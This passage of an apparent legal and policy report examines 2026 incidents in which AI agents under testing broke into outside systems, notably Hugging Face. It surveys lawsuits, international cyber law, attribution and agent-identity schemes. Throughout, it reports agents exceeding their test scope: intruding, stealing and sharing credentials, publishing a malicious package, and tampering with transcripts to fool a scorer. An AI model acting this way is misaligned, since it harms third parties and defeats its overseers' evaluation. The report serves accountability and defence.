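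The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models and call the development of superintelligence itself an unlawful practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). These demands make the case harder to win than LASST's. A court that finds a company's testing unsafe can order safer tests, but freezing a whole line of research would require a much stronger link between the research and the harm. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

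Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 September, he asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order could protect third parties, but the original case is about ChatGPT's users.

Other states are still gathering information. Fifteen attorneys general had jointly requested records by the time LASST sued, and Alabama has issued a subpoena, which, unlike a request, a state can ask a court to enforce. Even a subpoena may produce little at first. California sent one in September and complains in its lawsuit about how little it received.

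A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and make employees answer questions under oath. The most valuable records would be those from 26 May to 9 July, after staff had seen agents reach the internet and before the intrusion began. They could show who received the warnings, what those people expected the agents to do next and why the tests resumed.

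## Applying the rules between states on collateral damage

The lawsuits against OpenAI are in American courts, but its agents also reached systems abroad. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in May to share test answers. California alleges that agents also took data from Australian government websites. The German and Australian governments could raise these cases with the United States. International law would then determine what one state owes another when a company's agents cause harm from the first state's territory.

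Much of that law grew out of disputes about soldiers, spies and pollution. Its best-known rule on harm to bystanders concerns collateral damage, harm to civilians or their property from an attack on another target.

### What armies may do to bystanders

The rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Article 57 requires commanders to choose methods that keep this harm low, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rule.

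The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand. Suppose an army shuts down the computers at an enemy radar station, expecting a nearby clinic to lose power for an hour. If that estimate was reasonable, the attack can be lawful even if the clinic loses power for a week. Learned Hand's formula for negligence also looks at expected harm. The military rule protects bystanders less than Hand's formula in one way but more in another, because the Protocol lets only a military advantage count against the harm, while Hand's formula counts any saving. Measuring a model's hacking skill gives a company no military advantage, so OpenAI could not defend the Hugging Face intrusion as acceptable collateral damage.

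The rule rarely applies to cyber operations, because it covers only armed conflict and most of these operations happen in peacetime. Even in wartime, it covers only "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence, and governments disagree about when a cyber operation is violent. The main guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which sets out how experts think existing international law applies to cyber operations. They wrote it at the invitation of NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, and it is not legally binding.

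| Effect of a wartime cyber operation | Does it count as an attack? |
|---|---|
| It injures people or breaks machinery | Yes |
| It stops a system until somebody replaces physical parts | Yes, according to most of the Tallinn experts |
| It stops a system for a while without physical damage | Yes for France, no for Israel |
| It deletes civilian data | Disputed; most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an "object" |
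| It only copies data | No |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants broader protection. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC raised the issue, including the protection of civilian data, at the United Nations on 22 July. On the narrowest view of what counts as an attack, Opus 4.7's deletion of a user account would not qualify even if an army had done it during a war.

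### The voluntary rules for peacetime

In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave online. A second group explained them in more detail in 2021. Three of the norms could be relevant to AI agents.

| Norm | What it asks of a state | How it might apply to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | Agents attack foreign systems from servers in the state |
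| Critical infrastructure | Not to carry out or knowingly support unlawful operations that intentionally damage services the public depends on | A state sends agents against a foreign power grid |
| Supply chains | To take reasonable steps to keep software and equipment trustworthy | An agent publishes a malicious package, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI |

The supply-chain norm fits the known incidents best because it expects states to take reasonable steps whether or not anyone knew of a particular attack. The territory norm fits less well because it covers "internationally wrongful acts", which are normally committed by states, while a company's break-in is usually only a crime or a civil wrong under national law.

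The 2021 report clarified what the territory norm requires. A state that learns of wrongful activity from its territory, or is warned of it in good faith, should take reasonable steps to investigate and deal with it. Under the report, states need not monitor everything on their networks, and a country is not responsible for an incident merely because it originated there.

All 11 norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores one does not owe anyone compensation for that reason alone. Governments still disagree about whether to add more. When a UN working group finished its negotiations in 2025, Western states wanted to concentrate on carrying out the existing norms, while another group of countries wanted to keep developing new ones, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The working group adopted its final report by consensus on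 11 July 2025. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, the group's main achievement was an agreement to create the first permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, now called the Global Mechanism.

The forum's first full session coincided with the Hugging Face disclosures. Delegates were discussing threats and voluntary norms on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial transcript, the Netherlands warns that agents are speeding up the development of threats such as convincing scam messages and the discovery of software flaws. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, records similar points from other countries. These points concern AI as a tool for attackers,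 which is a different problem from an agent that breaks into a foreign company without anyone telling it to.

The next chance to discuss that problem is from 7 to 11 December, when smaller thematic groups meet, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure. In July, Egypt asked for discussions based on real cases, and an agent that strays into another country's systems would be a good one. New Zealand, however, wants the forum to avoid duplicating the UN's other work on AI.

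### Due diligence

Some governments think the territory norm also reflects a binding duty of due diligence, which in international law means taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from one's territory. The idea owes much to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The explosions killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

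The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to cyber operations. It covers operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences there, even if they cause no physical damage. The duty requires a state that knows about such an operation to take whatever feasible measures would stop it. Most of the experts would also hold a state responsible if it should have known. They did not think the duty requires a state to prevent operations nobody has started planning, or to monitor its networks for operations.

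CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online guide to cyber law, treats the duty as binding but notes that Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom has done so even though it won the *Corfu Channel* case. New Zealand says only that it is "not yet convinced" that a specific duty for cyberspace exists. The European Union's *EU Statement* to the July session includes due diligence among the rules that states must follow. Kenny (2023) sides with the sceptics, arguing that duties of this kind come from rules about particular activities and that no general duty exists from which lawyers can derive new ones.

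Israel objects that the comparison with environmental law is misleading, because a government can usually supervise a polluting power plant, whereas most of cyberspace is in private hands. That is a fair point about a criminal with a laptop, but it is less persuasive about a test like OpenAI's, which a well-known company ran on its own infrastructure. A government could inspect that company, license its tests or require it to report accidents, much as it does with a power plant.

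Even if states accepted the duty, a stray agent could lead to an international dispute only if the consequences were also serious. Using a German wiki as a noticeboard is very unlikely to count as serious. Stealing many people's health records from a government database might, particularly if the theft disrupted the service or exposed the patients.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two operations that spread well beyond their targets show how these rules work, and why governments judged them so differently.

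In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. But its makers designed it to do physical damage only if it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz, and to stop spreading in June 2012. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network and reported no damage.

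The NotPetya malware appeared on 27 June 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through updates to a popular accounting program, then spread through their networks to businesses in many other countries. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blame Russia's military, but Russia denies responsibility.

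| Rule | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Probably did not apply, since there was no open armed conflict | Arguably applied, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting; wiping computers may or may not count as an attack |
| Critical infrastructure | The norm did not exist yet | Hard to reconcile with the norm, since the program disrupted hospitals, ports and banks |
| Supply chains | The norm did not exist yet | Hard to reconcile with the norm, since the program abused trusted software updates |
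| Due diligence | Little use against the makers, because a state answers directly for its own operations | The same |

Due diligence would also have been a poor basis for a claim against Ukraine. Much of the damage reached the rest of the world through computers in Ukraine, but Ukraine did not know about the attack and was its main victim. It was in a similar position to the Modal customer whose container the agents used as a base. This is why the knowledge requirement matters, and why the UN experts were right that an attack's origin does not settle who is responsible.

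Stuxnet's makers apparently used the computers of outside companies to reach the plant at Natanz, and thousands of other owners had to remove the program. If a state can be responsible for foreseeable effects, as Marques (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, the spread should count as well as the damage at Natanz, because spreading beyond the intended target is a known risk of such programs. Stuxnet has a much better reputation because it usually did very little on computers that were not its target.

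### Precise, limited and controllable

Governments have developed a rough standard for responsible cyber operations from cases like these. An operation should hit only its intended target, have limited effects if it goes astray, and remain under its operator's control. Britain published the clearest version in 2023, in the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. The force, which runs the country's offensive cyber operations, commits to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. It says it designs its tools to be predictable and controllable, with risks in proportion to the result it wants. The Record noted that the British government contrasted this approach with "reckless" operations, including NotPetya.

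These are a government's promises about its own conduct, and the public can't easily check them because the force does not generally confirm its operations. Ministers, an independent commissioner and a parliamentary committee oversee the force in private. The standard is still useful for judging agents because it describes what a careful state thinks it should be able to promise before it deliberately breaks into a computer.

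The agents in the 2026 incidents would fail this test badly. Opus 4.7 was imprecise. It attacked a company because its name resembled the target's, whereas Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of machinery. Mythos 5's package did not confine its effects either. It collected credentials from a security company that happened to install it, where Stuxnet would probably have done nothing. The damage was tiny compared with NotPetya's, but the fault was similar, because in both cases the software did harm when it reached the wrong computer.

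Predictability may be the hardest part of the standard for agents to meet. An ordinary program usually does the same thing under the same conditions. But in Anthropic's unedited reruns, Opus 4.7 sometimes engaged with the real company's system and sometimes left it alone, so no commander could promise in advance which would happen. OpenAI also lacked control in July, since it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

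### Does a state have to mean it?

Lawyers had begun to study autonomous cyber tools well before these incidents. Liivoja, Naagel and Väljataga wrote an early overview for CCDCOE in 2019, which led to a book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. Haataja (2024) examines how such tools fit the rules on force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty in an Australian Army paper, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. This literature mostly concerns tools that a state uses itself, so it helps more with a military agent that does something unintended than with a private one.

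Intent is one of the main difficulties in applying these rules, because they differ on whether it is required. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state breaks the rule against intervention in another state's affairs only if it means to coerce that state. They did not require intent for a violation of sovereignty, such as damaging equipment in another country without permission. If an army's agent wrecked a foreign hospital's computers by mistake, the army's state could therefore have violated sovereignty without breaking the rule against intervention.

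Marques would rely on effects and foreseeability throughout. On this approach, a state that deploys an AI tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should be held responsible for the harm that predictably follows, even if nobody can reconstruct why the tool acted as it did. The approach resembles Ayres and Balkin's proposal for civil law. Marques supports it by citing the 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice measured an armed attack by its "scale and effects".

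The court has sometimes considered intent, however. In the *Oil Platforms* case in 2003, the United States said it had acted in self-defence after a missile and mines hit ships in the Persian Gulf. The court rejected this partly because there was no proof that Iran had aimed the missile at American ships or laid one of the mines with the specific intention of harming them. A state whose power grid fails because of a foreign army's runaway agent might therefore have a good claim for compensation but a weak case for responding with force. This seems sensible, because an accident that has already ended does not call for self-defence.

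*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) is more pessimistic than Marques. It argues that operations started by AI systems fall into an "accountability vacuum", because rules for technology platforms don't cover states and the law of armed conflict assumes human operators. Marques has the better argument about state-run agents, since the state is responsible for choosing to run them. The accountability gap is much wider when a company runs the agent.

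### When a private agent engages its state

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Applying them to AI agents gives quite different results depending on who runs the agent.

| Who runs the agent | Does the agent's conduct count as the state's? |
|---|---|
| A state body, such as an army | Yes, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |
| A company that the state directs or controls in that operation | Yes, usually |
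| A company acting for itself, whose intrusion the state later adopts as its own | Yes |
| A company acting for itself | No, though the state may answer for failing to take reasonable steps |

OpenAI's July test belongs in the last row because nothing public suggests that the American government ordered it. Contracting with a company, holding shares in it or licensing it would not be enough to change this, because the state has to direct or control the particular operation.

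The harder case is an agent that does more than the state asked. Suppose a ministry hires a company to disable one criminal group's server, and the company's agent also takes over a foreign hospital's computers to reach it. Under the Commission's commentary, the state's responsibility depends on whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Taking over the computers looks incidental. If the agent had started mining cryptocurrency on them, as Alibaba's agent did on Alibaba's own machines, the state would have a better argument that the mining was unrelated to the mission.

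The British case comes closest to engaging a state's responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, and it was running Mythos 5 when the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. Britain cannot call the test a private matter, as a government could if a company had run it. Nor would it help Britain to show that the agent had gone beyond its task.

Britain would still be responsible only if it had breached an obligation it owed to another state. The attack did no known harm, and Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. France treats a state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of French sovereignty. If the agent had got into a computer in France, the two governments could have agreed on the facts and still disagreed about whether Britain had broken the law.

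### When nobody noticed

When a private company runs a test, a due diligence claim against its government depends largely on what the government knew. OpenAI's disclosure in July came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so the American government could not have stopped the attack by responding to it. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but what a company's staff know does not count as the government's knowledge.

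*Corfu Channel* allows a court to infer knowledge in some cases. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines from evidence that it watched the strait closely and that its lookouts could have seen anyone laying them. Albania's control of the water was not enough by itself. This reasoning does not easily apply to agents, because a government does not normally see what happens inside a company's servers. It would apply better if officials had received the company's logs or had staff at the test.

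A government that monitors less will therefore know less, and may be harder to blame. American reporting rules make this problem worse. According to Newsroom America, laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the takeover of the German wiki, which outside researchers found first. NotPetya caused about ten times the damage needed to meet the financial threshold, but an agent could do a great deal of harm abroad without reaching it.

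Judging governments by what they should have known would give them less to gain from not looking. But states have not agreed that such knowledge is enough to breach the duty, and the Tallinn experts rejected a general obligation to monitor. The American government can learn from the 2026 disclosures that hacking tests can spill over, but not that a particular company's next test will hit a particular country. A court might treat that general warning as sufficient if the same company had repeated accidents and officials did nothing, but this would extend existing law considerably.

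The victim can supply the missing knowledge by telling the government where the attack is coming from. The UN keeps a directory of official contacts for this purpose. But the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days, which is little time to trace an attack, find the right official and have someone stop it. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* observes that for small countries, the failure also happens in a jurisdiction they cannot reach, and even if someone is responsible, there may be nobody they can readily compel to act.

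*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the EU monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and become less dependent on American models. It was published on 6 July, three days before the agents took over the Modal customer's container. Monitoring could help a European government notice an intrusion sooner and send a warning that the other state could not later deny having received. Using European models would do less to protect outsiders, since an American agent can attack a European company that has never bought an American model.

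### Telling an accident from an attack

Schneier asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, and wrote that this "would be an international crisis". The prediction is plausible, because American officials might suspect the Chinese government before they had much evidence. The rules would still be the same as for OpenAI, and China would not be responsible for a private company's accident merely because the company was Chinese.

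At first they would have little evidence to work from. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that a victim may have to make legally important decisions before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face's own first guesses about the operator were wrong. Its records would have shown an intruder working through somebody else's computer and taking private code and the keys to its cloud accounts and internal messages. A foreign intelligence service might want much the same things. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* also cites METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. METR could tell from the agents' reasoning that these efforts were meant to fool an automated scorer. An American investigator without access to a Chinese company's records might reasonably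 suspect that spies were hiding their activity.

Even a server address in China would be weak evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, as cited in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), an operation's origin in a government's own systems is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. The paper distinguishes three facts that investigators need to establish: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. In the July case, technical records could link the intrusion to OpenAI's system, but only OpenAI's internal records could show what the people who started the test had asked for.

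The same evidence could reassure one government and not another, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators find that the intruders searched for answers to a public hacking test, and that this is ten times as likely in an accident as in a state operation. The last column shows how likely a state operation should then seem for each initial level of suspicion.

| Suspicion of a state operation before the discovery | Suspicion afterwards |
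|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |

An official who began with a 10% suspicion of OpenAI could largely dismiss it, while one who began with a 90% suspicion of a Chinese company would still think a state operation about as likely as not. A clever intelligence service could also plant such evidence, which would make it less than ten times as likely in an accident as in a state operation. The Netherlands complained in July that states already hide behind proxies to deny involvement. Claiming that an agent had escaped from a test would give them another easy way to do so.

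The operator could best support such a claim by letting the victim check it. It would have to hand over the original task, the agents' complete records and the time of each action, which the victim could compare with its own logs. If the harm was an accident, the records should begin with an ordinary test and show the agent turning to the victim only when it needed something. Even METR's access to OpenAI's records left important questions unanswered. A Chinese company would need to give comparable access to someone American officials trust, perhaps against its own government's wishes. Offering help before anyone asks and promptly cancelling the stolen credentials would also support the company's claim, although a spy could do both after getting what it wanted.

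Chinese reactions to the real incident were more mixed than the hypothetical might suggest. According to ChinaTalk, some commentators quickly presented it as dangerous American AI losing control, while others focused on how Chinese organisations should protect themselves. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that although the attacking models and the victim were American, Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence.

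Misjudging an accident could also have legal consequences for the victim's government. International law lets a state respond to a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers. They are lawful only if another state is responsible for the act. If the United States disabled servers in China and the intrusion turned out to be a private company's accident, the United States could itself have broken the law. Sanctions, export controls and the expulsion of diplomats usually need no such proof, so an unsure government could begin with those. The other government could then retaliate in the same way before anyone had examined the agents' records.

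## Identifying agents so that victims can find the operator

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in without knowing who was running the agents, and most victims would be in the same position. They can see network addresses, logins and commands, but they need to find someone who can stop the agent and answer for the damage. Hugging Face found the operator four days later, partly by luck. An agent identifier is meant to make finding the operator routine.

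### An AI, a particular agent and a responsible party

A victim may learn that a visitor is an AI, which agent it is, or who is responsible for it. A victim can learn one of these without the others, though people often treat them as the same discovery.

| What the victim knows | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is an AI | Hugging Face worked out that AI agents had attacked it | Which agents they were, and whose |
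| Which agent it is | The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh's reputation called itself MJ Rathbun | Who was running it |
| Who is behind an address | The commands sent to Hugging Face came from a Modal customer's container | Whether that customer had sent them, which it had not |

Victims can also easily mistake a model's name for its operator's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs contain the name of a future Claude model. Anthropic would have built that model, but somebody else might have deployed it. The paper uses "thin identity" for the link between an AI's action and the human or company behind it, and argues that a court cannot begin to assess negligence without that link. In July the model's name would have identified the right company, but when a business runs an agent on somebody else's model, the name identifies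 only the developer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that investigators be able to establish what an agent was authorised to do, as well as whom it was acting for, using credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, passed on exposed logins by sharing them on a message board.

### What the label would contain

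*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, along with live monitoring and activity logs. The simplest identifier would show only that a request came from an AI. A fuller one would be unique to one agent and link to an "agent card" listing details such as its developer, user, goal and tools. Because the card can reveal a lot about the user, the paper suggests matching the amount of detail collected to the harm an agent could do.

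A follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposes labelling each instance, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions or if someone has hijacked one of them. The label would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and could link to past incidents and to the agent that created the instance. In the paper's example, a scammer's agent creates several others to make phone calls, perhaps using different AI companies. The phone company records their labels, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

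In July, instance labels would have shown Hugging Face that it was dealing with one operator, because about 700 labels would have pointed to a single test. OpenAI could have used them to identify which test to stop. The labels would also have distinguished the test from OpenAI's ordinary traffic as a customer, which a server address could not do.

A label can make an agent's operator traceable without displaying anyone's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a car's number plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. They use the term "identity binding" for verifying a person or company's identity and linking it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

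None of this would show whether the user had authorized the agent's actions. An agent often logs in as its user, so the website can identify only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent. South, Marro and colleagues designed such a scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), using the systems that already let people log in to one website through their account at another.

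### One signed request

The scheme depends on digital signatures, which use a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if somebody has changed the message or signed it with a different key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed that exact message, though that person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key.

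Suppose a researcher called Ana wants an agent to download one private dataset from her account at a hosting site. The steps below combine the credentials that South and colleagues propose with the request signature from *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard. The draft covers only the agent's signature and leaves users and permissions to other systems.

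1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email. It gives her a signed token, a small digital record confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. A second token contains the agent's identifier and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. Ana signs a third token, which delegates the task. It refers to the other two, permits the agent to read that one dataset and expires after an hour.
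4. The agent asks the site for the dataset and attaches the tokens. It also signs the request with a private key belonging to the company that provides the agent, and includes the web address where that company publishes the public key.
5. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, confirms the tokens with the identity provider and compares the request with Ana's permission. If everything matches, it sends the dataset.

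| Party | What it can check | What it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | What the agent may do, before she signs | A copy of the permission |
| The agent's provider | Which account started the agent and what it asked for | The whole session, including what the agent read and did |
| The identity provider | That Ana logged in and registered this agent | Which sites asked about her tokens, and when |
| The hosting site | That the signature is valid and the permission covers this dataset | The key's address, the tokens, the file and the time |

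If the agent then requests a second dataset, the site can refuse because Ana's permission does not cover it, even if the agent has concluded that the dataset is part of the task. South and colleagues recommend writing permissions as lists of files and services that ordinary software can enforce, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. An AI model could draft the list from Ana's instructions for her to approve. But if she gets too many approval requests, she may stop reading them.

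If the site later finds that someone has misused the dataset, it can give the agent's provider the time and the agent's identifier. The provider can then find the session, and the two companies can compare records. The site cannot tell from the signature alone whether the agent is well behaved or who operates it.

Another weakness is that the signature can cover as little as the site's name, which lets anyone who intercepts the request reuse the signature for other pages on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and the one in their sample request lasts just over three hours. An agent can restrict its signature to one page, but the draft does not require this.

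### What agents disclose in practice

At the end of 2025, few commercial agents identified themselves in a way that would help victims find the operator. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood on 31 December.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of telling users or outsiders by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
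| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests | 1 |

The index records what companies had documented, and its researchers did not test the agents, so some agents may disclose more than the index records. Companies' practices may also have improved since then. The index excludes products that companies use only internally, so OpenAI's research model could not have appeared in it. The one agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI already had the technology when its test agents reached Hugging Face without an identifier.

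The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working to make signing more common. Its working group on web bots approved a first version of Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The two editors, who work at Cloudflare and Google, point out that anyone can copy the name a program gives itself, and that many customers of a cloud company may share the same addresses. A signature avoids both problems and should be cheaper for a small company than buying its own block of addresses.

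Signing does not stop an agent from abandoning its web address and setting up another whenever it likes. The draft's editors do not try to prevent this because the system is for "honest clients that want to be recognised". They also warn that a website cannot infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

The American standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to find out which standards organisations use to identify their agents and control what they can do. NIST (2026) also asked for advice on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means making it hard for someone to deny an action later. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November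 talk by one of its authors (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

NIST's project is mainly about businesses managing their own agents, but it could also help outsiders, because a company that can tell its agents apart can answer a victim's questions sooner. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, reports that there is still no standard way to record the chain when one agent hands part of a task to another, and that both NIST's project and industry guidance treat this as an obstacle to adoption.

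The best-known disclosure laws are meant to keep people from mistaking an AI for a human. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law requires disclosure of who runs an agent, and neither would have much effect on an agent that deals only with another company's computers.

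### Testing labels against the Hugging Face intrusion

If OpenAI had labelled every agent in its July test and Hugging Face had checked every label, the benefit would have depended on how each request arrived.

| How the agents reached Hugging Face | Whose identity the request carried | Would a label have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from an OpenAI server | OpenAI's | Yes, by showing which test the visitor came from |
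| With a user's exposed login | The user's | Only if the agent kept its own label as well |
| Through the Modal customer's container | The customer's | Only if the agent kept its label on the relayed requests |
| With keys taken from Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's | Probably not |

An agent that uses a stranger's credentials appears to be that stranger. This can hinder an investigation more than a missing label would, because suspicion may fall on the stranger, who is also a victim. Voluntary labels therefore work best for agents that cause little trouble and fail when victims most need to find the operator.

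More elaborate proof of identity would not necessarily solve this. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes verifying the operator with biometrics and proving mathematically that an agent is running the approved code. These checks would expose an impostor or a tampered program, but in July the rightful operator was running its own software, so the agents could have passed both checks and still attacked.

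Labels would work better if agents did not control their own. OpenAI could have sent all outgoing traffic through a separate system that signed each request. Requests from the Modal container to Hugging Face would still have looked like the customer's, but OpenAI's requests to the container would have carried its signature. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI about a week earlier if the logs it recovered from the container had included those signatures. This assumes that the agents could not have bypassed the signing system, which is a large assumption for agents that had reached the internet without permission.

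### Refusing visitors without a label

Websites could make labelling less voluntary by turning away unlabelled agents. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with services where an agent can have a large effect, such as those that move money or contact people. A service could also admit unlabelled agents but limit how much they can do. Both are sensible first steps, because a universal rule would hinder a lot of harmless software for little gain.

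A website first has to recognise that an unlabelled visitor is an agent. Tests that tell people from machines are unreliable and will become less reliable as models improve. A site could instead demand proof that every unlabelled visitor is human, but this would burden people to control agents. It would also be impractical for a platform like Hugging Face, where ordinary programs download files all day.

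Agents can also look elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did when it searched for an email provider that did not require a phone number. A persistent agent may likewise look for a service that does not require labels, so one such service can undermine the precautions of many others. The incentive to find one could even lead an agent to borrow a login that it would otherwise have left alone.

Chan and colleagues suggest a gentler way to encourage labels, by considering them when deciding liability. A court might treat a missing label as evidence of carelessness, especially if adding one would have cost almost nothing. This would pressure the operator, who can be sued, without relying on every website to recognise every agent.

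### Registries and deposits

A registry would help a website find out more about a label. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an early draft, describes a list of agents with cards of information about them. But a listing guarantees little if anyone can join for free and return under a new name after causing trouble.

Requiring a deposit would make it more expensive to re-register under a new name. Suppose each operator had to leave $500 with the registry and would lose it if its agent harmed someone. At 5% interest, an operator whose agent harmed no one would give up $25 a year, while one that caused harm and re-registered would lose $500 each time. The registry could also use the forfeited money to compensate people whose losses might be too small to justify suing, such as the owner of the storage account at Organization 1.

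A deposit would have done little about the July attack. OpenAI had not used a disposable name, and $500 is trivial for a company of its size. A much larger deposit would deter big companies but exclude almost everyone else. Deposits would work better for individual operators, like the unknown person behind MJ Rathbun, provided the services their agents use require registration. The registry would need someone to decide disputed claims, because otherwise people could collect deposits by inventing damage.

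### Records and credentials that do not depend on a label

An agent can omit its label, but it usually needs a model and a computer to run, and the companies that supply these may have records of what it did. In July OpenAI had extensive records of its agents' actions, so the missing step was connecting those records with the victim.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it. A website places a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where an intruding agent is likely to read it. The canary reaches the company hosting the model as part of the agent's input. An authorised investigator can ask the company to look for the canary and identify the session and account. This method does not require agents to register in advance or identify themselves to every site they visit.

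A canary would have suited the Hugging Face case better than a voluntary label, because it would still have reached OpenAI's model if the agent had used a stranger's login or computer. Hugging Face would not have known which company to ask, but it could have asked several to search their records for the canary. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI would have had to include its internal tests in the search. If the agent had been running on a downloaded model at home, nobody could have searched its records.

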